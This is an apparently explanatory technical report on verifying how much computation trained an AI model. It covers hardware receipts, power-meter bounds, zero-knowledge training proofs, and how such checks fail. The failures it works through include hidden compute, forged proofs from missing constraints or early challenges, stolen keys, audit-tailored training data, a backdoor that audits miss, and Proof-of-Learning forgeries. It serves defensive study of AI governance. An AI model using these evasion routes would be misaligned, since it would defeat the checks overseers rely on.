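If a verifier could lose track of 1,000 chips for a year, its checks would be adequate for a training limit of 10²⁷ operations but useless for a limit of 10²⁴.

### Receipts that travel with the results

One way to count the computation used to train a model is to have the chips record it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read everything that goes in or out. It holds a private key and can sign statements about what the chip has done. If somebody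 tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key.

During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results, such as gradients and portions of the weights. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every result it sends, recording how many operations went into that result. The next processor adds its own chip's work and passes on the new total. A verifier can trace a finished model's receipts back to the random numbers its training started from and obtain the total. The processors can also combine the receipts into a single statement, such as that the model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the details.

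Petrie and colleagues require the receipts to identify where the operations took place, because adding up totals alone would count the same work repeatedly. If eight chips each compute a gradient from the same weights, all eight receipts include the computation behind those weights, and adding them would count it eight times. After ten such steps, the sum would count the earliest operations more than a billion times.

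In the worked example, an adapter trained for 5,000 private steps would come with receipts for those steps, even if the trainer left them out of the record. But the receipts would also cover the base model's training if its developer used such chips. To enforce a limit on the fine-tuning alone, the verifier would have to subtract the base model's training or accept the published base model as a starting point with a count of zero.

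The 49 discarded runs would not show up, because nothing they produced went into the released adapter. The search for settings would not show up either, because a person can read a learning rate off one screen and type it in elsewhere. Text from a larger model is the hardest case. Its receipt could in principle stay attached to it, but once the text has left the protected chips as an ordinary file, it looks like any other text when it comes back. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer might bring in extra computation disguised as training data. They call this an open problem but expect it to be solvable.

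The design also requires a great deal of trust in the hardware. The enclosure has to withstand a government that owns the chip and has years to try to break into it, and all parties must be able to inspect the design and monitor the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. They think these would need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns the devices and where they are.

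### Accounting for a whole facility

To show that a forbidden run did not take place, Petrie and colleagues would combine the receipts for everything a data centre did. Under this method, which they call compute accounting, the operator shows that none of the work contributed to such a run and that the operations add up to what the chips could have done in that time. The method covers discarded runs, searches and synthetic data production, because all of them use chip time that the operator has to explain. A company running weather simulations on the same chips would have to account for those too.

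Accounting for all of a chip's computation is difficult because honest training rarely comes close to the chip's peak speed. At half speed, the worked example takes two hours and twenty minutes, and in that time the chip could have carried out another 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A verifier who compared the declared operations with peak capacity would find as much unexplained computation as declared computation. Over a month, 1,000 such chips would leave 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, which is more than the strictest of the proposed treaties allows for a whole training run.

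The verifier can account for chip time more tightly by comparing run times. It re-runs a declared job on the same type of chip, checks that the result matches the record and notes how long the job takes. If the job takes up the whole period, little time remains for anything else. The operator then has to explain only the idle time, and the verifier needs a way to confirm that idle chips really were idle. Three of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include re-running declared jobs, and four include cryptographic proofs of training.

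To replay a job, the verifier needs access to the data and software, or a secure computer that can run them without showing them to the verifier. Replay must also cover every kind of job, because an operator could label an undeclared training run as something else. The timing is reliable only if the operator used the declared software. A faster program with the same output would leave the operator spare time that the replay could not reveal.

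These checks assume a complete list of chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellite images are a dependable way to find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. They are much less useful below that size because the cooling equipment resembles that of an ordinary commercial building. Nobody can rule out an actively concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The paper notes that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but the paper estimates that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

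Even if the records of all known facilities were accurate, a hidden facility with 10,000 chips could pass a training limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations in less than three days. It would need more than six years to pass a limit of 10²⁷.

### What power measurements can exclude

Chips already in use have no guarantee processors, but every operation takes energy, and the operator's software cannot alter a meter on the power cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tightly such a meter limits undeclared work. They express the answer as

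β = C_hidden / C_max,

where C_hidden is the most undeclared computation that the energy reading cannot exclude, and C_max is the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period in the declared number format. At β = 0, the reading would rule out any hidden work. At β = 1, the machine could have hidden as many operations as it could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else. The value can exceed 1 because chips handle some formats faster than others. The A100, the chip in the study, has twice the peak speed with 8-bit whole numbers as with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

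A reading leaves room for hidden work because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the meter shows only the total. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest run might have produced. Kimpson and colleagues arrive at the limit

β ≤ min( [h(r₁ − r₀) + e] / r_c , (1 − h)γ ).

h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_c is the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation. e is the uncertainty, per operation of capacity, about the energy used for everything except computation, such as idling, and γ is the peak speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. The first expression is the work that the unexplained energy could power, and the second is the work that would fit into the time the declared work leaves free.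 The smaller of the two applies, and the verifier has to assume the least favourable h.

With values measured on A100s, β is 1.16 in the worst case, when the verifier has only the energy reading and confirmation of the declared number format. Each later condition in the table adds to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
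| Energy use of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model components that the study measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never as low as a cold chip's | 0.059 |

Only the first row resembles something a verifier could do today. Re-running the work helps little unless the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe that from outside. Without that knowledge, β stays at about 1. The third condition is an assumption about what the trainer would want to compute, and it may not hold for a trainer with other plans.

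The 1.16 figure is an upper bound and may be higher than real hardware allows, because it combines the least favourable value of every quantity. In an experiment on one chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid computation equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case with an energy reading and a known number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too much for almost any limit.

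The calculation assumes that nobody can falsify the meter reading and that the declared work took place. If the work did not take place, the trainer could have used the energy for something else. A proof of training or a replay can establish that it did, so power measurement supplements those checks but cannot replace them.

The figures come from the built-in energy counter of one chip model. A meter on the cable would also register cooling and losses in the power supply, which would make β larger. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a facility with many chips. But if their lowest figure applied to 10,000 A100s over a year, those chips could still perform about 5.8 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, which is nearly six times the strictest prohibition and less than 1 per cent of the most permissive. With a figure of 1.16, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶.

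### A proposal for the largest training runs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang claim that a working system for verifying the initial training of the largest models could exist in about 36 months and slow training by roughly 2 to 10 per cent. They contrast this with an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They also expect the system to arrive sooner than special chips, which they estimate will take six to ten years.

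The trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full specification of a training step. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer. The auditor later picks steps at random. The trainer repeats each one on its own processors, and a program that generates zero-knowledge proofs checks a random selection of the numbers against the published hashes. Checking only a selection accounts for most of the saving in computation. If 1 per cent of a matrix's entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries misses all the errors with a probability of 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

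The proof also includes a running total of operations, which must never exceed a limit that the trainer declared at the start:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t) ≤ F_max.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning lacked this training limit. However, F_step is taken from the specification rather than measured on the chips, so the total covers only declared operations. To catch undeclared ones, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a device, preferably owned by the auditor, that hashes the traffic between machines in the data centre. Large training runs exchange data between machines at every step, so if the device registers more exchanges than the record has steps, the trainer has left steps out of the record.

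Most of the figures behind the claim are calculations.

| Part of the system | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% slower | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% slower | estimate for software yet to be optimised |
| Proving one complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model | 7 hours on 1,024 processors | calculated from an assumed proving speed |
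| All checks on a run costing 100 million dollars | about 326,000 dollars | calculated for an assumed mix of checks |

The measured slowdown grew with text length, from 1.6 per cent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 per cent at 8,192. The measurements did not cover a common way of splitting single layers across several chips, for which exact repeatability currently causes a much larger slowdown.

Nobody has yet proved a complete backward pass of a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that processors use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that failure would force them to redesign the system. They aim first to demonstrate such a proof on a model with one million parameters, 405,000 times smaller than the one in their cost estimates. The design does not yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts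 models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important at the frontier.

The auditor also checks only a sample of the steps. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, a single false step has a 99% chance of going unchecked and, as with other replay schemes, could contain a large amount of undeclared training. The traffic monitor might detect the additional exchanges between machines, but only if the extra training ran on monitored machines and needed more than one of them.

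The checks would also miss synthetic data, because the trainer can generate the text elsewhere and then commit to it like any other dataset. The monitor doesn't catch small runs either. The worked example fits on a single chip, so a trainer could repeat it 50 times without sending anything over the network.

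## When a proof verifies but the guarantee fails

Even when a trainer records all of its training and every proof about the run verifies, what a reader concludes from those proofs can still be wrong. The proofs may establish less than the reader assumes, a bug in the proof software may let false statements verify, or an attacker may control a key or device that the verifier trusts. None of these failures requires breaking a hash function or any other cryptography.

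### Honest training on chosen data

Luck and colleagues studied audits in which a company proves in zero knowledge that a hidden model is accurate. In their running example, the model decides insurance claims, and the company saves money whenever the model denies one. An auditor supplies test cases, and the company proves that its committed model gets nearly all of them right.

If the company sees the audit cases before it commits, it can build its training data around them. Luck and colleagues worked out how to do this for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of threshold questions. The training data contain the audit cases with their correct answers, surrounded by slightly different cases all labelled "deny". A tree trained on these data in the ordinary way answers the audit cases correctly and denies almost everything else.

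The company trained the model correctly and committed to that same model, and the accuracy on the audit cases is real, so the company has broken no rule that a proof could enforce. Adding a proof of training would not help, because that proof would verify too. In one attack, the certified model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh samples from the same population.

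Similar tricks work for other properties. A model can treat two groups almost identically in the audit and then almost as differently as possible afterwards. Differentially private training adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. A company that enters one person's record several times can still prove that it followed the procedure, but that person gets much less protection than the certified level. The company doesn't even need to know the audit data for this attack.

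An auditor may not notice anything odd in the training data, because the company can add more copies of the audit cases until the two datasets have nearly the same averages and variances. Forged data made this way passed the standard tests for both.

The attack has a smaller effect on neural networks, which are harder to steer this precisely. On employment data, a network averaged 88.82 per cent on the audit cases and 69.83 per cent on held-out data. That gap is still large enough to defeat many audits, but the experiments provide little evidence of how large it could become for a fine-tuned language model.

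Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are open to the attack as described. The other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses public data, which their papers suggest doing.

### The repair and its limits

The fix is to make the audit data independent of both the model and its training data. The company first commits to the model, then the auditor draws fresh cases, and then the company produces its proof. Liang and colleagues' protocol for language models follows this order.

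Luck and colleagues calculate how much such an audit guarantees. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts any model whose error on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. A model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this probability is below one in a thousand. If t is 5 per cent, the auditor accepts an observed error of up to 7 per cent and can be confident that the true error is at most 9 per cent. With only 1,000 cases, the same confidence requires a δ of about 0.06, which raises the bound on the true error to about 17 per cent.

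Each audit normally reveals its test cases, so the next audit needs new ones. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives, using cryptography to hide the cases during the audit and running continuous checks on customers' queries, but leave the comparison to future work. They have no complete fix for claims about the training itself, such as differential privacy, because the trainer supplies the data. Each person in the data could sign their own record, which would expose duplicates, but nobody has shown how to do this efficiently or proved that it stops other forgeries.

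Even a sound audit of this kind covers only average behaviour on the population the auditor samples from. It would miss a backdoor like the one in *BADENGRAM* unless a sampled prompt happened to contain the trigger.

The checks on the worked example leave the same gap. The trainer can prove that it started from the published 8 billion weights, took 1,000 steps and used the 64,000 committed sequences. But the trainer also chose those sequences, and if they teach the model to comply with harmful requests, every hash still matches and every step still verifies. These checks may be enough for a regulator who only wants to limit the amount of training. A platform that wants to know whether the model's safety training survived has to test the finished model, with prompts it chooses after the trainer has committed.

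Luck and colleagues found this problem by running certified models on data that the audit had not used. Testing the verifier with tampered inputs could not have revealed it, because the attack does not alter any inputs. In such a test, a perfect verifier would reject every change to the weights, batches or learning rate, even over thousands of attempts.

### A step counter with a missing constraint

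A zero-knowledge proof relies on equations called constraints, which a developer has to write. The trainer's software fills in all the hidden values, known as the witness. A dishonest trainer can replace that software and choose any values that the constraints allow, and the proof will still verify.

Suppose a circuit counts the steps of a run correctly and the final count is c. It still has to show that c is at most 1,000. Proof systems have no built-in "less than or equal", and their arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, so developers usually write the difference in binary:

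1,000 − c = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 512b₉, with bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for each i.

The second condition forces every b to be 0 or 1. Ten such digits can represent only the integers from 0 to 1,023, so the conditions have no solution for a run of 6,000 steps, where the difference is −5,000.

This small check can fail in several ways:

- The developer computes c but leaves out the comparison. The counter reaches 6,000 and nothing happens.
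- The developer leaves out the condition on the digits. The trainer sets b₀ to −5,000 and the other digits to zero.
- The developer allows 31 digits instead of ten. If p is 2,130,706,433, then −5,000 and 2,130,701,433 are the same number in this arithmetic, and the latter fits into 31 digits.
- The comparison uses the step number in the public statement, but no constraint ties that number to c. The trainer states 1,000 and proves 6,000 steps.

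That value of p comes from software described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which proves that a committed language model produced a given text. A small prime makes the proofs faster, but some sums inside a language model can reach about half of p. Solberg therefore gives limits for every constraint and proves that none of them can wrap around.

A lookup proof can also accept a wrong value when there are too many lookups. The usual proof counts occurrences modulo p, so a wrong value that occurred exactly p times would count as zero. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion table lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens, which is over 300 times p. Sable avoids the problem by splitting the lookups into smaller groups. Tests on a small model would not reveal the fault, because it requires more than two billion lookups.

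Developers also have a reason to remove constraints, since each one makes proving slower. According to *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026), checks on intermediate values, such as limits on their size, make up as much as 48.7 per cent of the constraints in the circuits it examined. Some of these checks are redundant, but a tool that deletes a necessary one makes the proof unsound.

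A proof system's soundness theorem does not protect against a constraint that the developer forgot to put in the circuit. The theorem for Liang and colleagues' protocol covers three ways to cheat: a false sum, a false table lookup, and opening a commitment to a second value. It adds up their probabilities over everything in the circuit, so a missing constraint contributes nothing to the total.

The verifier's code can contain the same kind of mistake. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* reports that the verifier of Jolt, a widely studied proof system, accepted an intermediate value from the prover without checking that it matched the value implied by the previous message. A dishonest prover could therefore combine two parts, each internally consistent, into a proof of a computation that never took place. The developers have since added the missing check.

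### Challenges that arrive too early

Many proofs depend on random numbers, called challenges, that the trainer learns only after committing to its values. The software usually derives them from a hash of the earlier messages, as in VeriLoRA. This technique, called the Fiat-Shamir method, is secure only if the hash covers every value the trainer could otherwise adjust.

Suppose the verifier has to confirm that two differences are both zero. One, a, is the difference between the actual and the stated number of steps. The other, b, is the difference between two further values in the proof. To save work, the verifier checks a single equation with a challenge r:

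a + r × b = 0.

If the trainer fixes a and b before learning r, a false pair satisfies the equation for at most one value of r, and real systems choose from so many values that r practically never takes that one. Suppose the trainer took 6,000 steps but claims 1,000, so a is 5,000, and the software omits b from the hash. The trainer can then compute r before choosing b. If r is 20, it sets b to −250, and the verifier accepts because 5,000 − 20 × 250 = 0, even though neither difference is zero.

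OtterSec (2026), a security firm, used faults of this type to break the soundness of six proof systems. The systems came from six different teams and had separate code, according to Rekt's *Default Settings*. The faults may still share a cause, because earlier mistakes of this kind came from research papers that did not fully specify what the hash should cover.

### How often this happens

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities that auditors and researchers reported in proof systems between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 124 could let a prover pass off a false statement as true. Ninety-nine were in the circuits, and 95 of those involved too few constraints. The most common causes were errors in translating a program's logic into constraints (34 cases), unconstrained inputs (25), and values that the software computed but no constraint enforced (14).

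The count covers only published faults, mostly in blockchain software. It doesn't give a failure rate, and many of the reports didn't include a working attack. But 75 of the 107 audit reports that Chaliasos and colleagues examined described at least one vulnerability specific to these proofs. The much newer software for proving training very likely has some too.

Little has been published about the security of machine-learning provers. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) lists an eleven-week security review of EZKL, which proves the outputs of trained models but not their training. The developer, Zkonduit, says version 21.0.0 was audited, but EZKL's *Security* page describes the software as unaudited and provided without guarantees.

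An audit applies only to the version the auditors examined. Axiom, which develops proof software, corrected a report about a vulnerability in another project. It first wrote that outside auditors had missed the fault in July 2025, then found that the faulty code was not in the version they had examined.

A mathematical proof of a protocol's security can also leave the software unverified. Solberg notes that Anthropic's FlashProve, another system for proving model outputs, has a computer-checked security proof for its protocol, but that its developers have only tested the programs that implement it. Automated auditing may help find faults that such proofs don't cover. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that their AI auditor found a critical fault in a library for the proof system OpenVM. The fault let a dishonest prover forge a type of equation that many cryptographic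 schemes rely on.

An attacker might exploit such a fault unnoticed, because a forged proof looks like any other and the data behind it are hidden. Cantina therefore advises operators to have a way to switch off proof verification when they begin to doubt its soundness. A verifier of training would also want the trainer to keep the recorded states and data, so that the verifier can recheck old runs after someone discovers a fault.

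### Which tests reveal a faulty proof system

Testing with tampered inputs catches some of these faults but misses others. The simplest test gives the trainer's normal software a record with 6,000 steps and checks whether the verifier rejects the result. But that software fills in the witness honestly, which a dishonest trainer would not do. A more demanding test modifies the software to insert false values into the witness. The table shows which of the faults above each test catches.

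| Fault | Normal software, 6,000 steps | Software that inserts false values |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with the limit | verifier accepts, fault visible | verifier accepts, fault visible |
| Digits can take any value | verifier rejects, fault hidden | visible if the test sets b₀ to −5,000 |
| 31 digits instead of ten | verifier accepts, fault visible | verifier accepts, fault visible |
| Stated number not tied to the counter | verifier rejects, fault hidden | visible if the test states 1,000 |
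| Value missing from the challenge hash | verifier rejects, fault hidden | visible only if the test calculates the value from the challenge |

Inserting random false values would almost never expose the last fault, because the tester has to solve the equation as an attacker would. A tester who doesn't already suspect the fault is unlikely to do that.

Chaliasos and colleagues found that fuzzing, which runs software on large numbers of generated inputs, can find cases where a system rejects true statements but often misses cases where it accepts false ones. They suggested testing with slightly incorrect witnesses instead. *Arguzz* (2025) describes such a test of six virtual machines that can prove the correct execution of any program. Varying the programs revealed eight faults that affected honest users but none that would let a false proof through. The three faults that would let one through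 appeared only when the test inserted errors into the execution. One of them, a missing constraint that let the machine confuse two inputs of an instruction, earned a $50,000 reward.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar result for four sets of tools that translate programs into constraints. The tests found seven soundness faults, six of them when the tools accepted a false witness. Some faults were in the translation itself, so a developer could have written every constraint correctly and still got an unsound proof.

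The formal guarantee in *Training Witnesses* relies on a virtual machine of the type that *Arguzz* tested. A trainer's successful proof of an honest run would not show whether that virtual machine also accepts dishonest runs.

### Stolen keys and compromised hardware

A flawless proof system can still depend on something the verifier has to trust, such as the publisher's signing key. Someone who steals that key can issue a valid manifest for altered base weights. The trainer's copy then matches the manifest, and all 1,000 steps are computed correctly from the altered weights.

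A verifier who saved the original hash when the publisher released the model would notice the substitution, because comparing hashes requires no key. A public log of all signed manifests would also help, since anyone could see that two of them were labeled with the same revision.

Some proof systems need a setup phase that uses a secret random value. The participants are supposed to destroy this value afterwards, because anyone who knows it can forge proofs. Other systems, including many based on hashes, need no such secret, but their proofs are larger and take longer to verify. Chaliasos and colleagues describe projects that wrap a proof of the second type in a smaller proof of the first, so anyone who knows the secret value can again forge the final proof. If the trainer alone ran the setup, they could have kept the value, so a valid proof is no evidence that they were honest.

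Attested hardware relies on keys inside the chip, but in 2025 academic teams extracted attestation keys from current server processors with inexpensive equipment. They needed physical access to the machine, and manufacturers generally do not promise protection against attackers who have it. A trainer who owns the data centre has that access. With an extracted key, the trainer could sign results for a program that never ran. In AFTune, the provider could then report a match for every sampled block.

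Testing a verifier with tampered inputs cannot show that a signing key has been stolen, because a signature made with the stolen key is valid and the verifier is correct to accept it. A tester can check that the verifier rejects revoked keys and signatures from the wrong key, but has to attack the trusted component to find out whether the signing key is safe. Liu and Sharma made a start on this by having an AI agent try to forge a record from their protected program.

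A second check with different assumptions can limit the damage. Chaliasos and colleagues describe systems that accept a result only if two different proof methods agree, and halt otherwise. Two proof systems may share a mistake, as OtterSec's six cases suggest, so attested hardware is better paired with replay on the verifier's own machine than with a second device of the same make. A trainer with a stolen attestation key would still need recorded states that pass the replay. If all 1,000 steps were invented and the verifier replayed each with a probability of 1 per cent, the forgery would go undetected about once in 23,000 attempts, but a single false step would still usually go undetected.

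## What a detection rate says about attacks that were not tested

To show that a verifier works, developers often tamper with records and count how many it rejects. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a test in which the verifier rejected all 1,800 tampered records. Those records concern AI agents, not training, but the verifier works much like the one for a signed manifest of base weights, and the developer of a training verifier could easily publish the same figure.

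### What the 1,800 trials covered

When monitoring software stops an agent and cannot resolve the problem itself, a named person has to decide whether the agent may resume. Fernandez's system records that decision. Six fields of evidence describe the stop, including its time, its cause and a unique event number. Four more give the person's name, the decision, its scope and the reasons for it. The person signs all ten fields with a private key.

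The verifier checks that the signature matches the named person's public key, that the person is on a register, and that nobody revoked the key before the event. It also checks that the record's time is within 300 seconds of the present and that its event number is new.

Fernandez signed 200 records, confirmed that the verifier accepted them all, and tampered with each in nine ways.

| Tampering | Vectors | Trials | Check that rejects it |
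|---|---|---|---|
| One field of evidence changed | 5 | 1,000 | signature |
| Signature replaced with random bytes or with one from an outsider's key | 2 | 400 | signature |
| Another registered person named as the signer | 1 | 200 | signature |
| Genuine record submitted after 360 seconds | 1 | 200 | age of the record |

Two of the five checks are enough for a perfect score. A verifier that ignored event numbers would also have rejected all 1,800 records, despite a serious fault: it would accept repeated copies of a valid record. Fernandez shows this in a separate experiment by submitting one valid record 1,000 times within the permitted period. The verifier accepted all 1,000 submissions without the event-number check, but only the first with it.

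The nine vectors also leave out the change an attacker would probably want most, from "deny" to "resume". The tests changed only five of the six fields of evidence, leaving out the event number, although Fernandez writes that they covered every field. The verifier should reject changes to these fields too, because the signature covers them, but the 1,800 rejections don't show that it would.

### The statistics of zero misses

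Suppose every tampered record has the same probability m of slipping through, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no misses in n trials is then (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any m for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The largest value left is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n for large n. For 1,800 trials it comes to 0.17 per cent. If the true miss rate were higher than that, a test of this length would produce at least one miss more than 95 per cent of the time.

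The trials are hardly independent, though, because a program that checks a signature does the same thing every time. If it rejects one record with an altered time, it will almost certainly reject the next. Fernandez's other experiments had all-or-nothing results. One tested 1,000 records at each of 13 sizes of clock error, and for each size the verifier accepted either all 1,000 or none.

If the 200 trials of a vector always agree, the test contains only nine independent observations, and the bound becomes

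m = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28 per cent.

Here m is the share of attack vectors that the verifier misses. Earlier, it was the share of tampered records. One could also argue that the eight vectors that fail the signature check count as a single observation.

| What counts as one observation | Observations | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Each vector | 9 | 28% |
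| Each check that rejected something | 2 | 78% |

Partial agreement between trials also weakens the bound. If trials of the same vector have a correlation of 0.1, a standard approximation from survey statistics makes the 1,800 trials equivalent to 1,800 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 86, independent trials. The bound then rises to 3.4 per cent.

Repeating a trial is more useful when the result depends on chance. A verifier that replays a random sample of training steps may catch an attack in one run and miss the same attack in the next, so 200 trials of that attack give a reasonable estimate of how often the verifier catches it, but not of how often it would catch a different attack.

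Even the 28 per cent figure is too optimistic, because it is valid only if the nine vectors are a random sample of all those that attackers use. Nobody has a complete list to sample from. Fernandez chose the vectors from a list of expected attackers, and five of the nine are versions of the same idea. The developers of training verifiers have also chosen which attacks to test.

Random selection would not solve the whole problem either, because attackers do not pick their methods at random. A trainer who has a copy of the verifier can test attacks in private. If the verifier misses 5 per cent of vectors, a trainer who tries 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it.

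### Guarantees that cover untested attacks

The signature in Fernandez's system protects against untested changes, and this protection does not depend on the number of trials. Altering any field of a signed record changes its bytes, so the record no longer matches the message that was signed. To get the altered record accepted, an attacker needs a valid signature on the new message, and nobody knows how to make one without the private key in fewer than roughly 2¹²⁸ operations.

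This argument applies to all ten fields, including the four that no trial altered. Testing could not provide the same assurance, because it would take about 10³⁹ trials without a miss to show statistically that the miss rate is below 2⁻¹²⁸.

In the worked example, comparing hashes gives the verifier the same kind of guarantee for the base weights, so nobody has to test a representative selection of changes. A verifier that compares the final step number with the limit of 1,000 also rejects any record that exceeds it, whether by one step or by nearly a million.

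Tests are still needed to check whether the program meets the argument's assumptions. A programmer may have skipped a tensor or ignored the result of a comparison, just as the developer of a zero-knowledge proof may leave out a constraint. Knowing what the test is for makes it easier to design. If the base model has 300 tensors, altering each one once would reveal any that the program skips. Altering the first tensor 300 times would reveal much less, even though both tests could result in 300 rejections out of 300.

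*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) compares a statistical detector with a guarantee of this kind. A document search system for a language model stores each passage as an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. An insider can smuggle data out of a company by hiding it in small changes to these numbers.

Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on unaltered embeddings and rated them on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of altered from unaltered embeddings and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They scored at least 0.85, and sometimes 1, against added noise, scaling and fixed offsets whenever the change noticeably moved an embedding's direction. Against small rotations, they never scored above 0.53 in a series of 35 settings. Rotations became easy to detect only when they carried a larger hidden message. A developer who had tested only noise, scaling and offsets could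 have published an impressive detection rate that did not cover rotations.

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, signs a hash of each embedding together with a hash of the source text and the name of the model that produced the embedding. If the embedding is later changed in any way, including ways Wanger did not test, it no longer matches the signed hash. Wanger calls this coverage "a property of the protocol" rather than a benchmark result.

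The guarantee requires a safe signing key and a trusted process for adding documents. This is hard to ensure, because Wanger's main attacker is an insider who can write to that process. If the insider can alter an embedding before the system signs it, the altered version will pass the signature check. The chained training record has the same weakness when nobody checks the starting adapter.

### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

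Replay with a numerical tolerance has no comparable guarantee, so its developers have relied more on tests. The first well-known scheme, Proof-of-Learning, passed its designers' tests in 2021 but failed against later attacks.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning so that a model's owner could show that they had done the work of training it. To save time, the verifier replays training only for the intervals between saved weights with the largest changes, on the theory that a forged record will contain unusually large ones. It accepts an interval if the result is within a fixed distance of the recorded weights. The designers tried to forge a record with less work than honest training would take, and could not.

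Another team then published a forgery method that exploited the fixed distance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, reproduced the method but found that it needed a lot of computation and did not work when the trainer saved the weights frequently. They developed two other forgeries, and the verifier accepted both in tests on image-recognition models. All seven designers of the original scheme were among the paper's eight authors, so a lack of expertise does not explain why they failed to break it in 2021.

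One forgery exploited the tolerance, which permitted the same distance at every step, however little the step moved the weights. This let a record pass even though its steps did not come from training, and checking every interval did not prevent it.

The other forgery exploited the way the verifier chose which intervals to check. The choice depended on the contents of the record, so a trainer could make sure that the verifier selected only valid intervals, even if the rest of the record was invalid. In the tests, a verifier that checked the five largest changes in each epoch never selected an invalid interval.

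Fang and colleagues also explain why these faults are hard to repair. For every training step there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts a given share of honest results. They prove that it exists, but nobody knows how to calculate it, because that would require a precise model of how rounding and other hardware noise affect training. As a partial remedy, they suggest making the tolerance proportional to the size of the step:

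‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the change that the verifier gets by repeating the step. A tiny step then gets a tiny tolerance. The rule also limits any difference in direction. With α = 0.1, the two changes can point at most about 6 degrees apart.

To safely check only some of a run's steps, the verifier would need what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset, which contains at least one invalid step whenever the run does. Nobody has a general method for finding such a subset that is smaller than the whole run. AFTune draws steps at random after the trainer has committed to the record, which stops the trainer from influencing the choice, but a single invalid step will still usually go undetected.

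Fang and colleagues also tried to construct a valid record for a finished model with less computation than training it would take. They tried rearranging the training data, inventing new data and designing special update rules, but none of these worked. They don't claim this proves security, because whether such a shortcut exists is an open problem in learning theory. They conclude that a scheme with formal guarantees will probably have to rely more on cryptography, particularly on commitments.

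### A repair that starts from types of attack

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security, 2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues try to avoid another round of attack and defense by defining what a forger can and cannot do before they choose a check. The forger may have the finished model, the training data and full knowledge of the training program, but must spend less effort than honest training takes. Under these and a few further assumptions, Chang and colleagues argue that any forgery worth considering either manipulates the training program or invents the data.

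Honest training leaves detailed information about real data in the saved weights, and both types of forgery should leave less. To test for this, the verifier works backwards from the saved weights to a small set of artificial images that would produce similar training. It trains three new models on those images and measures how accurately they classify real images. If several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record leads to the highest accuracy.

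Chang and colleagues tested this on all six combinations of three model designs and two image collections. Each time, they compared the honest record with seven forged records from four known attacks. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest record had the highest accuracy in all six combinations, although in the closest case its accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forged record had the highest accuracy in six of ten settings. In the worst case, the honest record's accuracy was 0.54 times that of the best forgery.

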